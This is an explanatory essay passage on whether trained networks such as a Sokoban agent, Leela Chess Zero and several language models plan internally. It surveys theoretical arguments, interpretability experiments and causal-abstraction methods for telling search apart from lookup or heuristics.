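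Ginsberg himself noticed that his argument might seem to prove that planning is impossible, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He answered that people evidently solve such problems by figuring out what to do, so a machine could presumably do the same if the environment is predictable enough.

I think he concedes more here than he intended. His count covers arbitrary plans, most of which have no more pattern than a list of coin tosses, but the plans a fast planner produces are not arbitrary. An engineer can turn any program that always finishes within a fixed number of steps into a circuit whose size depends on those steps and the program's memory, not on the number of possible inputs. Breadth-first search on a 10-by-10 grid would become a circuit of ordinary size, although the plain table has 10³⁴ rows. The counting argument therefore rules out the table but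 not every other way of preparing the behavior in advance.

### Small plans and fast plans

Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, considered the debate ingenious but inconclusive, and asked a more exact question. Their planning problems consist of yes-or-no facts, actions that require some facts and change others, and a goal. They required a universal plan to reach the goal from every state where this is possible, to be small, and to choose each action quickly. Its size and the time it takes to choose each action could grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, not exponentially.

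They proved that no such plans exist for planning problems in general unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. The hierarchy is a series of increasingly broad classes of problems, starting with those a computer can solve quickly and those whose solutions it can check quickly. It collapses if the classes stop growing at some level. Most complexity theorists believe the classes keep growing, but nobody has proved it.

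The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to make each of n variables true or false so that all the clauses on a list are satisfied, where a clause is a condition such as "A or B or not C". With three variables per clause, there are at most 8n³ different clauses. The planner has actions that fix a variable as true or false, and others that tick off a clause once one of its variables satisfies it. At the start, every clause that isn't on the list is already ticked, and the goal is to tick the rest. This is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and it takes at most 8n³ + 2n actions. A small, fast universal plan could therefore be used to decide quickly whether a given puzzle with n variables has a solution. By an earlier theorem of Richard Karp and Richard Lipton, if such a plan existed for every n, the hierarchy would collapse.

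The task becomes easy if we drop either the limit on size or the limit on time. Without the limit on size, a programmer can store the first step of a shortest plan for every state in a table, and the robot can find the right entry quickly. Without the limit on time, a planner of fixed size can work out a shortest plan again before each action. Jonsson and colleagues point out that the plan has to be a shortest one. Otherwise the planner might flip a switch on in one state, flip it off in the next, and never get any further.

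This theorem covers a whole class of problems as they grow, so a plan could fall short of its standard by failing on a few hard cases. It also doesn't apply to finding routes on a grid, because breadth-first search is small and fast.

A system that only has to reach the goal eventually needs neither a table nor a search. Jonsson and colleagues show this for problems in which the system can always undo its last action. Their program moves at random, counts its moves, and gives up if it hasn't reached the goal after a set number. On an open 10-by-10 grid, their upper bound on the average number of moves to reach any goal is 18,000.

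*Universal Plans* (Timperi, LaValle and LaValle, 2024) removes even the randomness. It uses the old name for something different, a single sequence of actions that solves every problem in a class, whatever the obstacles, starting point and goal, while the robot executes it blindly. On a grid where bumping into a wall has no effect, we can build one by hand. We write a route that solves the first combination of walls, start and goal. Then we work out where those moves would leave the robot in the second combination, add a route from there to the second goal, and continue through the list. The sequence is extremely long, but the program reading it needs no information about its surroundings. The row counts therefore apply only to systems that match the planner's moves, or at least its efficiency, and eventually reaching the goal is much weaker evidence of planning.

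### An analogy with automata

Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares the relation between goal-directed behavior and its mechanism to a standard result about finite automata. These are machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed number of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads from the current state to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic automaton, a symbol may allow several next states, and the machine accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state.

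For any nondeterministic finite automaton, there is a deterministic one that accepts the same strings, but it may need exponentially more states. Suppose an automaton must accept exactly the strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. A nondeterministic automaton can do this with 21 states, because at each 1 it can branch, with one branch counting the symbols that follow and the other continuing to look for a later 1. A deterministic automaton can't branch, so it needs a different state for every possible sequence of the last twenty symbols, which takes 2²⁰ states, or over a million.

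Nobody can tell from the accepted strings alone whether an automaton is deterministic or nondeterministic. Xu therefore calls a machine *behaviorally* nondeterministic if a nondeterministic automaton is the simpler description of what it does, and *mechanistically* nondeterministic if its internal transitions really are nondeterministic. The million-state machine is only behaviorally nondeterministic. Similarly, a giant table filled in by a planner would be goal-directed in its behavior but not in its mechanism.

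One commenter objected that nobody can build a nondeterministic mechanism, since a real machine either does one definite thing or chooses at random. In practice, a program would simulate the 21-state automaton by tracking which of the 21 states are currently possible, which takes 21 bits of memory and some calculation at each symbol. The program gives the same answers as the million-state machine without guessing or storing a million states.

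Xu's main conjecture is that an agent with goal-directed behavior will also have a goal-directed mechanism, which he describes as one we can separate into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. In a narrower version, an agent that tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimization. Xu proposes both only under further assumptions, such as sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently diverse environments. Diversity would help because it adds rows until the table is too large, but this doesn't explain why the mechanism used instead should be an optimizer.

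### A world model in the rows

A theorem about agents with many goals does establish something about what those agents contain. For example, the corridor's fifteen-row table stores "right" for a reward on cell 5 and "left" for a reward on cell 3 when the agent is on cell 4 with one move remaining. Someone who knew that the entries were good and that moves never misfire could work out where each move goes.

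Those two rows would be less informative on an icy floor, because the best entries are the same whether a move succeeds 75% or 99% of the time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of an agent with longer goals can reveal these probabilities.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, doesn't choose at random, and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a sequence might require reaching one state eventually and another on the next step. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best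 possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the corridor is icy and runs go on indefinitely, and we want the probability that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. We give the agent a goal that it can satisfy either by reaching cell 4 at most r times in its next 100 attempts at that move or by reaching it more than r times. Its first action must commit it to one of these options. If the true probability is 0.75, an ideal agent bets on "more than r" while r is small and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 75. We can therefore estimate the probability from the value of r at which the agent switches.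 A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, but its success rate limits how far off the switch can be.

A bet on 100 attempts has a depth of 201, because each attempt adds two subgoals and the first action adds one. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the formula puts the estimate within 0.061 of the true value of 0.75. At a depth of 20,001, the estimate is within 0.0061.

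Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, yet the average error of the reconstructed probabilities was low and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Long goals are essential to the method, because a second theorem shows that if an agent is good only at goals one step ahead, no procedure can recover anything about these probabilities from its policy.

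*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that don't see the whole state and, if δ is below ½, to agents that choose partly at random. The environment's rules can still be estimated when choices are partly random, but less accurately.

A giant table can satisfy the theorem as well as a planner can, because the calculation, like MEG, uses only the policy. Suppose a table has a row for every history and every goal. In its rows for the icy corridor, the stored first action changes between r = 74 and r = 75. The table therefore contains a world model, even though it never predicts anything while it runs. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

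### Between the table and the search

One might combine the theorem with the row counts to argue that an agent is a planner. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, as 2^(2ⁿ). No physical table could have a row for every goal at any substantial depth, so, the argument would go, an agent that handles them all must contain a world model and can't be a plain table.

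An agent with a world model still doesn't have to search. The bets used in the proof are enough to recover the whole world model, and a program could handle them by storing the probability of each result of each move, along with which way to go from each cell to reach any other. Given a bet on 100 attempts, it would compare r with 100 times the stored probability, pick a side, and follow its stored directions back to cell 3 after each attempt. The program would be small and nearly perfect at these bets, and its world model could be read directly from the stored probabilities. But it would never generate a series of actions to see where they would lead.

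Simple rules can cover huge numbers of situations without a world model. An empty grid with a million squares on each side has 10²⁴ combinations of position and goal, and "step toward the goal" gives a shortest route in all of them. Walls make that rule fail, but other simple methods can still work. In a maze without loops, a program can find the route by repeatedly blocking off dead ends, apart from the start and the goal, until only one path is left. This works in every such maze and takes little memory. It is debatable whether this counts as internal search, since the program never compares candidate routes.

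A network could also contain a large collection of narrower rules, each suited to a certain arrangement of walls, that together come close to a planner on the mazes anyone is likely to try. Xu leaves open whether such a "grab-bag" of heuristics can reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments, and how much earlier optimization the heuristics can store. A commenter replied that two maze solvers with different mechanisms will behave alike only in the mazes used for training and testing. That is probably true of a grab-bag and a search, but an experimenter can show it from behavior only by finding a maze where the heuristics fail.

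## Looking for search inside trained networks

Even when a network's heuristics work in every maze an experimenter tries, the experimenter can still look at what the network computes before each move. Four kinds of evidence would point to search: future actions that can be read from the network's internal activity, plans that change its behavior when edited, signs that it compares alternatives, and results that improve with more computation. We know that the corridor planner searches and the three-row table doesn't, so we can check how each would do on these tests.

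On cell 3, the planner goes through all four sequences before it moves. Its memory then contains "right, right", so an observer could read the second move before the planner makes the first. The table has retrieved only one "right", but the observer could still predict its second move because its runs from cell 3 always continue to the right. When a system acts deterministically in a predictable world, its present situation determines all its later moves, and a flexible enough probe can learn to work them out from the input alone. Finding future actions in a network's activity is therefore evidence of search only if a simple probe can read them much better from that activity than from the raw input.

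Editing is a stricter test than probing. If someone swaps the scores of "left, left" and "right, right" just before the planner compares them, the planner goes left, so changing a predicted result two moves away has changed the current move. In the table, changing the row for cell 4 affects only what happens on cell 4. A programmer could add a column to the table that lists the later moves of each run, and a probe would read the whole plan there, but editing that column would do nothing because the program never uses it.

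The planner's comparison leaves three losing sequences in its memory, each with a score of 0, while the table has no losing candidates. A table of action probabilities does hold a number for every action, but those numbers existed before the run and don't come from predictions made during it.

Extra computation helps the planner as well. If it had to stop after its first two sequences, it would have considered only those that begin with a left move, so it would go left. With time for all four, it goes right. The table gives the same answer however long it runs.

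Passing only one of these tests is weak evidence of search, since some heuristics also refine their answers over time. A network that passes all four is not a plain lookup table, though its exact algorithm may still be unknown.

### Sokoban

The most complete evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network called DRC that plays the game well. DRC learns by trial and error, and its designers gave it no explicit world model. It carries its internal activity over from one move to the next and updates it in three rounds, called *ticks*, before each move.

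Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network plans. To meet their definition, it must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and its plans must influence its actions. They used very simple probes, each reading the 32 numbers that one layer kept for one square of the board. One set of probes was trained to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never".

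These probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' outputs on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, occasionally with an arrow missing. The network can't have memorized whole boards, because even without walls, an 8-by-8 board with a player, four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion arrangements, and the network trained on 250 million moves.

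Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. The unedited network takes the short route. They marked squares on the short route as "never" by adding the pattern the probe had learned for that answer, and used the same method to mark the first square of the long route with that route's direction. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

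| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns redirected the player in about 30% of levels, though the rate varied widely between patterns, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. The contrast is clearest for boxes in the third layer.

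The edits appear to have changed a plan that extended beyond the next move. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows themselves changed, and after four moves they traced the long route. Taking the long route alone would not show this, because they rewrote "never" on the short route at every step. If that only blocked the short route, reactive rules might still have followed the long one without any plan.

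Bush and colleagues had less evidence that the network compares alternatives. In selected examples, the arrows first followed a short route that wouldn't work and then switched to a longer one that would. The evidence on extra computation was more systematic. At the start of 1,000 levels, the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 additional ticks. During this pause, the arrows became increasingly accurate predictions of what the player later did. Across 50 versions of the network saved during early training, those with more accurate arrows also tended to solve more additional levels when given such a pause.

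### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another trained copy of DRC and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network has three layers with 32 *channels* each, and each channel holds one number for every square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Other channels represent the remaining directions or the player's own movements. The researchers classified 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the plan.

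They tested this by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous move. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Since erasing more channels could do more damage, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

The next question was how the network forms the plan. Suppose a box has to travel down and to the right to reach its target. The network first marks a few squares next to the box and the target. Its connections then extend these marks into paths, one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. Some connections continue a path in a straight line, while weaker ones turn it. If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the path and erase it, and another path can then take its place.

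Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down, and saw both become active in the network. The channels for "down" and "right" inhibit each other on the box's square, so the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between those channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network represents alternatives and has a mechanism for choosing between them, which Bush and colleagues' examples could only suggest.

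Taufeeque and colleagues also cite a finding by Guez and colleagues that the network's solve rate improves by 4.7% when it processes the first view of a level ten times before moving. The gain is modest, but extra processing would not improve a lookup table's solve rate at all.

These results fit the definition of internal search quite well. The network generates partial routes, and its connections encode where each push would take a box. The targets supply the goal, and competition between channels selects a route. However, the network doesn't calculate the length of each route and pick the shortest, as a textbook planner might. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, yet the numbers in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The network usually picks short routes because they connect to the box sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make it choose the longer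 of two paths.

The network constructs routes that it hadn't stored by repeatedly applying simple local rules, such as the rule for extending a path by one square. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a 40-by-40 level, although the network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It solved the level after they strengthened the path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4. This was a single demonstration, but they found the same path-extending connections and competition between channels in four other trained copies. One could still call the whole network a collection of memorized heuristics, but breadth-first search also consists of simple local rules that it applies repeatedly.

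Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, later gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. Du and Chung divided Bush and colleagues' paper into 11 findings and withheld them from the agents, which recovered 8.33 on average. The agents were better at using probes to read the network's future moves than at editing its plans, and they missed that it plans both forward and backward. The study has limited value as a replication because Chung worked on both papers and the agents' language models may have encountered the original in training.

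### Chess and Go networks that learn from search

The Sokoban network had to discover planning through trial and error. Many game-playing networks instead learn to imitate a system that already searches. Imitation could produce either an internal search or a large store of good responses.

AlphaGo's original policy network learned from moves by human experts and then from games against itself. People choose many of those moves by looking ahead, so the network learned partly from the results of human lookahead. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to predict the moves that AlphaGo Zero itself selected by search. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves for the network to learn from. Without the search, such a network is something like the corridor table that a planner filled in, except that it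 also responds to positions that were not in its training data.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, did this for chess on a large scale. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a short program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction.

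The resulting network reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a board in its training data, so, like the Sokoban network, it can't have been retrieving whole boards. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large networks can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based estimates.

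A network can approximate the estimates without approximating the search. Ruoss and colleagues didn't look for future moves inside the network, so their results don't show whether it searches internally or relies on good general heuristics. The only comparison of alternatives they describe is in the outer program, which compares finished scores. They also trained a small version whose outer program looked one move ahead by making each legal move and scoring the resulting board. It solved 77.5% of puzzles, against 83.3% for the version without this step, apparently because it had less training data. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how much search a system does.

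Some of the network's mistakes look like those of a player without a plan. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves get nearly the same top score, and the network has no memory of which line it was following. It may switch between different ways of winning until the game is drawn. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to help it finish such games.

Search still adds a great deal when networks like these have access to it. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine, had a rating of 2292 without search and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. With a gap that large, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it. For AlphaZero, the corresponding ratings were 1777 and 2470. But these gains are evidence of search in the program around the network, not inside it. The network itself has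 a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every position, easy or hard.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside Leela's policy network to test whether it represents a follow-up move while it is still choosing the first move. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activity for each of the board's 64 squares. To make look-ahead likely, the researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the follow-up move wins.

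A simple probe identified the follow-up move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random connections.

For the causal test, they used *activation patching*, which copies activity from one run of a network into another. They changed a detail of each position, such as the location of one piece, in a way that affected Leela but barely affected the weaker network. Then they copied the activity for a single square from the changed position into a run on the original. In layer 10, doing this to the landing square of the follow-up move lowered the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

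They also found a component that moves information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. It contains thousands of numbers that control how much each square draws on every other square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of these numbers to zero had an effect large enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

A heuristic could produce some of this. Experienced players recognize mating patterns at a glance, and a network that did the same might store "something decisive happens here" on the crucial square without considering any moves. Jenner and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by studying components that follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When the follow-up was a rook move, they stopped the rook components from carrying information away from the rook's landing square, so the network couldn't use what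 the rook would do from there. In 60% of puzzles with a long enough winning line, blocking the matching components was at least as damaging as a drop from 50% to 18%. Blocking components for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to compute some consequences of a move that hasn't happened yet. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines, and they called what they found look-ahead rather than search.

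*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) took up that question with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. A comparison between the lines would produce this effect, since making one option look worse should favor the other. Cruz also found signs of moves further along a line, up to the seventh move counting both players, though a probe could detect these only weakly. Even so, Cruz concludes that the results can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

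A network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output didn't. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The same patching and probing methods showed that the look-ahead was working in these puzzles too, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

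Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favored safe play. When they shifted the network's activity to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. They also checked whether Leela's training, which rewards a network for matching the moves that a search favors, had taught it to prefer the wrong moves, but on these puzzles a search would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

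We therefore have three of the four kinds of evidence for Leela, but the evidence that it compares lines of play is weaker than in Sokoban. Nobody can give its network more time on a position, because every run ends after 15 layers. Its play gets stronger from layer to layer, but this isn't quite the same test, because training shapes the last layer to produce good moves, while earlier layers only have to pass on useful information. In the forgotten puzzles, the later layers also made the answer worse.

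### Language models that prepare for a later word

Language models write one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of one. Probes can often read something about later tokens, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough to show planning. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable later tokens but doesn't need a plan to write them. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it both to write a particular later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to that word.

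Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Among five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found internal features that represented the anticipated word. Switching these features off made the correct "an" less likely. In sentences where a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely.

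This passes the editing test, but a stored association between financial records and the phrase "an accountant" could have the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen consider a similar objection, that the model treats the whole phrase as one long word. They point to sentences about how many dogs are left, where the model must choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Smaller models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so a model can calculate the answer without using it to choose the verb. Even a model that does use it only needs to work out one later word and doesn't have to compare different continuations.

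Rhyming verse requires more preparation. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model represented "rabbit" in advance, and editing that representation changed both the rhyming word and the words before it. The Qwen-3 models showed little of this. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

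Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probing with patching on couplets, using models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme unusually well at the line break. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of the completed lines to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because these models kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line. In those two models, the rhyme at the line break was like the unused column in our table, readable but with little influence on what came next.

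The estimate for Gemma is based on five pairs of prompts and has a wide margin of error, from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five components that carry the rhyme to the line break. But the edit changes which sound the next line should end with, and someone who remembers that a line must rhyme with "fright" hasn't yet planned the line. These experiments provide good evidence that one model prepares for a distant requirement, but no evidence that it weighs different ways of meeting it.

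### A language model in a maze

Gridworlds are closer to the problems that planners solve. Arghal and colleagues tested whether GPT-OSS-20B represents its surroundings and its route internally. They used a probe to predict what was in a cell from the model's activity and the cell's coordinates. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Its map was blurry because it labeled several cells near the true position as the goal or as the model's own location.

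The probe was itself a small neural network, and simpler linear probes reached at most about 39%, so the probe's own calculations may have produced part of the map. The map is also mostly information about the input, which a heuristic would need as much as a planner would. In 11-by-11 grids, the decoded map fit the model's moves less well than the real grid did, with 84% of moves optimal on the real grid and 77% on the decoded one.

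A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the first move right in 40% of cases before the model had written any reasoning and in 54% afterward. It got all of the first four moves right in 13% of cases before the reasoning and 9% after. Beyond eight moves, its success rate was close to zero both before and after.

Arghal and colleagues compared these results with random guessing, which would get the first move right 25% of the time and four moves right 0.4% of the time. That baseline is easy to beat, since in an open grid someone who knew only that the goal was above and to the right could guess the next move about half the time. A probe that reads the grid itself, as in Bush and colleagues' experiment, would be a stricter comparison. Arghal and colleagues also didn't edit the decoded routes, and they left causal tests for later work. Their results therefore provide only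 one of the four kinds of evidence, in a fairly weak form, and heuristics about the goal's direction could account for much of it.

Their low scores aren't good evidence that the model has no plan, either. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, yet the probe identified that move only 54% of the time. If the probe often misses that move, it could easily miss a route as well.

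### Search on the page

GPT-OSS-20B could also have planned in the reasoning text it writes before each move. In the corridor, a model could write that "left, left" ends on cell 1, that "right, right" ends on cell 5, and that it should therefore go right. That would be a search under our definition, even if nothing resembling a route appeared in the model's activity before it began to write.

Writing makes this possible by adding computation and memory. Each new token requires another pass through the network, and later passes can use results that earlier ones wrote down. One pass might only retrieve the fact that moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, and another might only identify cell 5 as the goal. A network limited to looking up facts like these could still search if it wrote them down and combined them in the right order. So failing to find a plan before the reasoning starts doesn't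 settle whether the model plans.

The four tests also apply to a model's written reasoning. An experimenter can read the proposed route directly, without training a probe, and see whether the model mentions alternatives and rejects them. They can also shorten or lengthen the reasoning and check whether the moves improve. Editing the text matters most, because a model could choose a move first and then write a plausible explanation for it. If someone changes the predicted endpoint of a route and the model still makes the same move, the prediction probably didn't affect the choice. Arghal and colleagues didn't try editing the written reasoning.

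Training can also move a search out of the text a model writes. Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models with Leela because both can learn from the results of search. Developers let a language model try many lines of reasoning on problems with checkable answers, then train it to favor the lines that succeed. With enough practice on similar mazes, a model might start giving the right move without writing out any routes.

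## Whether internals settle which algorithm is running

We know that the corridor planner compares scores because its programmer wrote the comparison into the code and labeled the stored numbers. A trained network has no such labels, so researchers must decide which activity stands for a route or a score before they can find a comparison inside it. Other researchers might label the same activity differently and find another algorithm.

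Philosophers have raised this problem for computers in general. On an early account, a physical system runs a program if we can pair its states with the program's states so that both sequences match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet, because if we can choose the pairing freely enough, almost any object counts as running almost any program. David Chalmers answered that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations mirror the program's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this answer using *causal abstraction*. Roughly, a system implements an algorithm if changing a part of the system has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm.

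### Matching the planner's scores

Let L be the system and H the algorithm. An intervention i sets some part of L to a chosen value, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. The function τ translates states of L into states of H. The two match if

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

for every permitted i. In other words, changing the system and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

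For the corridor planner on cell 3, let H have one variable for the score of each of the four move sequences, and a rule that picks the first move of the highest-scoring sequence and goes right in a tie. Each variable matches the place in memory where the planner stores that score. With the reward on cell 5, "right, right" scores 1 and the others score 0. If we change the score of "left, left" to 2, H predicts a left move, and the planner goes left. If we change it to 1 instead, H predicts a tie and so a right move, and the planner goes right. H and the planner also agree for every other combination of scores.

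The three-row table has nothing to match these variables. Its move on cell 3 depends only on the row for that state, which holds either "left" or "right", while the algorithm needs four parts that can change independently and still affect the decision. Storing four more numbers in the table and calling them scores wouldn't help, because they wouldn't affect its moves, just as the added column of later moves didn't. The table matches a simpler algorithm that takes in a situation and returns an action, but so does the planner.

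Network researchers usually copy activity from one run into another, as in activation patching, and check the result against the algorithm's prediction. Suppose the planner runs with the reward on cell 5, and we copy in scores from a run with the reward on cell 1. Copying only the score of "left, left" produces a tie, so the planner still goes right. If we also copy the score of "right, right", it goes left. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the system does what the algorithm predicts.

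Networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss the task of judging whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and found no groups of neurons that matched the two intermediate results. They did find a match after rotating the space of a layer's activity, which replaces the individual neurons with fixed mixtures of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations, which someone has to choose.

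### With no limit on the translation

An unrestricted translation can make even a lookup table match the planner's comparison. Suppose the reward can be on cell 1, 3 or 5, and consider only the first move. A table program turns the reward's position into a row number and retrieves the action in that row. It uses three rows, which hold "left" for cell 1 and "right" for cells 3 and 5, since a reward on cell 3 produces a tie and ties go to "right". We then add thirteen rows that are never used, two holding "left" and eleven holding "right".

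Four scores that are each 0 or 1 have sixteen combinations. The planner goes left in three of them, where at least one sequence beginning with a left move scores 1 and both of the others score 0. The padded table also has sixteen rows, three of which hold "left". We can pair every combination of scores with a row that holds the planner's move for it, and give the three rows in use the scores the planner would compute. Raising the score of "left, left" then means switching the program to the row paired with the new combination. The program's move always matches the planner's, so under this translation it implements the comparison. But we had to work out the planner's choice for all sixteen combinations to make the pairs, so we did the comparison ourselves when we built the translation.

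Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. If researchers may use any reversible translation of each layer's activity, a network matches every algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

- The network solves the task.
- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
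- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in their proper order.

The padded table meets similar conditions, since it has a different row for each position of the reward and at least one row for each action. Sutter and colleagues admit that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but think it holds well enough in practice.

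The theorem shows only that a suitable translation exists, so they also tried to learn translations from data. They started with a three-layer network trained on the task with two pairs. Rotations matched the two-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. A more powerful translation, itself a neural network, matched almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex translations reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random connections. But for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every translation, apparently because the translations weren't powerful enough.

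Sutter and colleagues' other task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest sizes never learned the task, but untrained models of every size matched the algorithm almost perfectly. Since an untrained model can't complete these sentences, the translation must have learned to do so itself. When the test sentences used names that weren't in the translation's training data, accuracy was low.

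### Several explanations of one small network

Limiting the translation doesn't always leave a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several different combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

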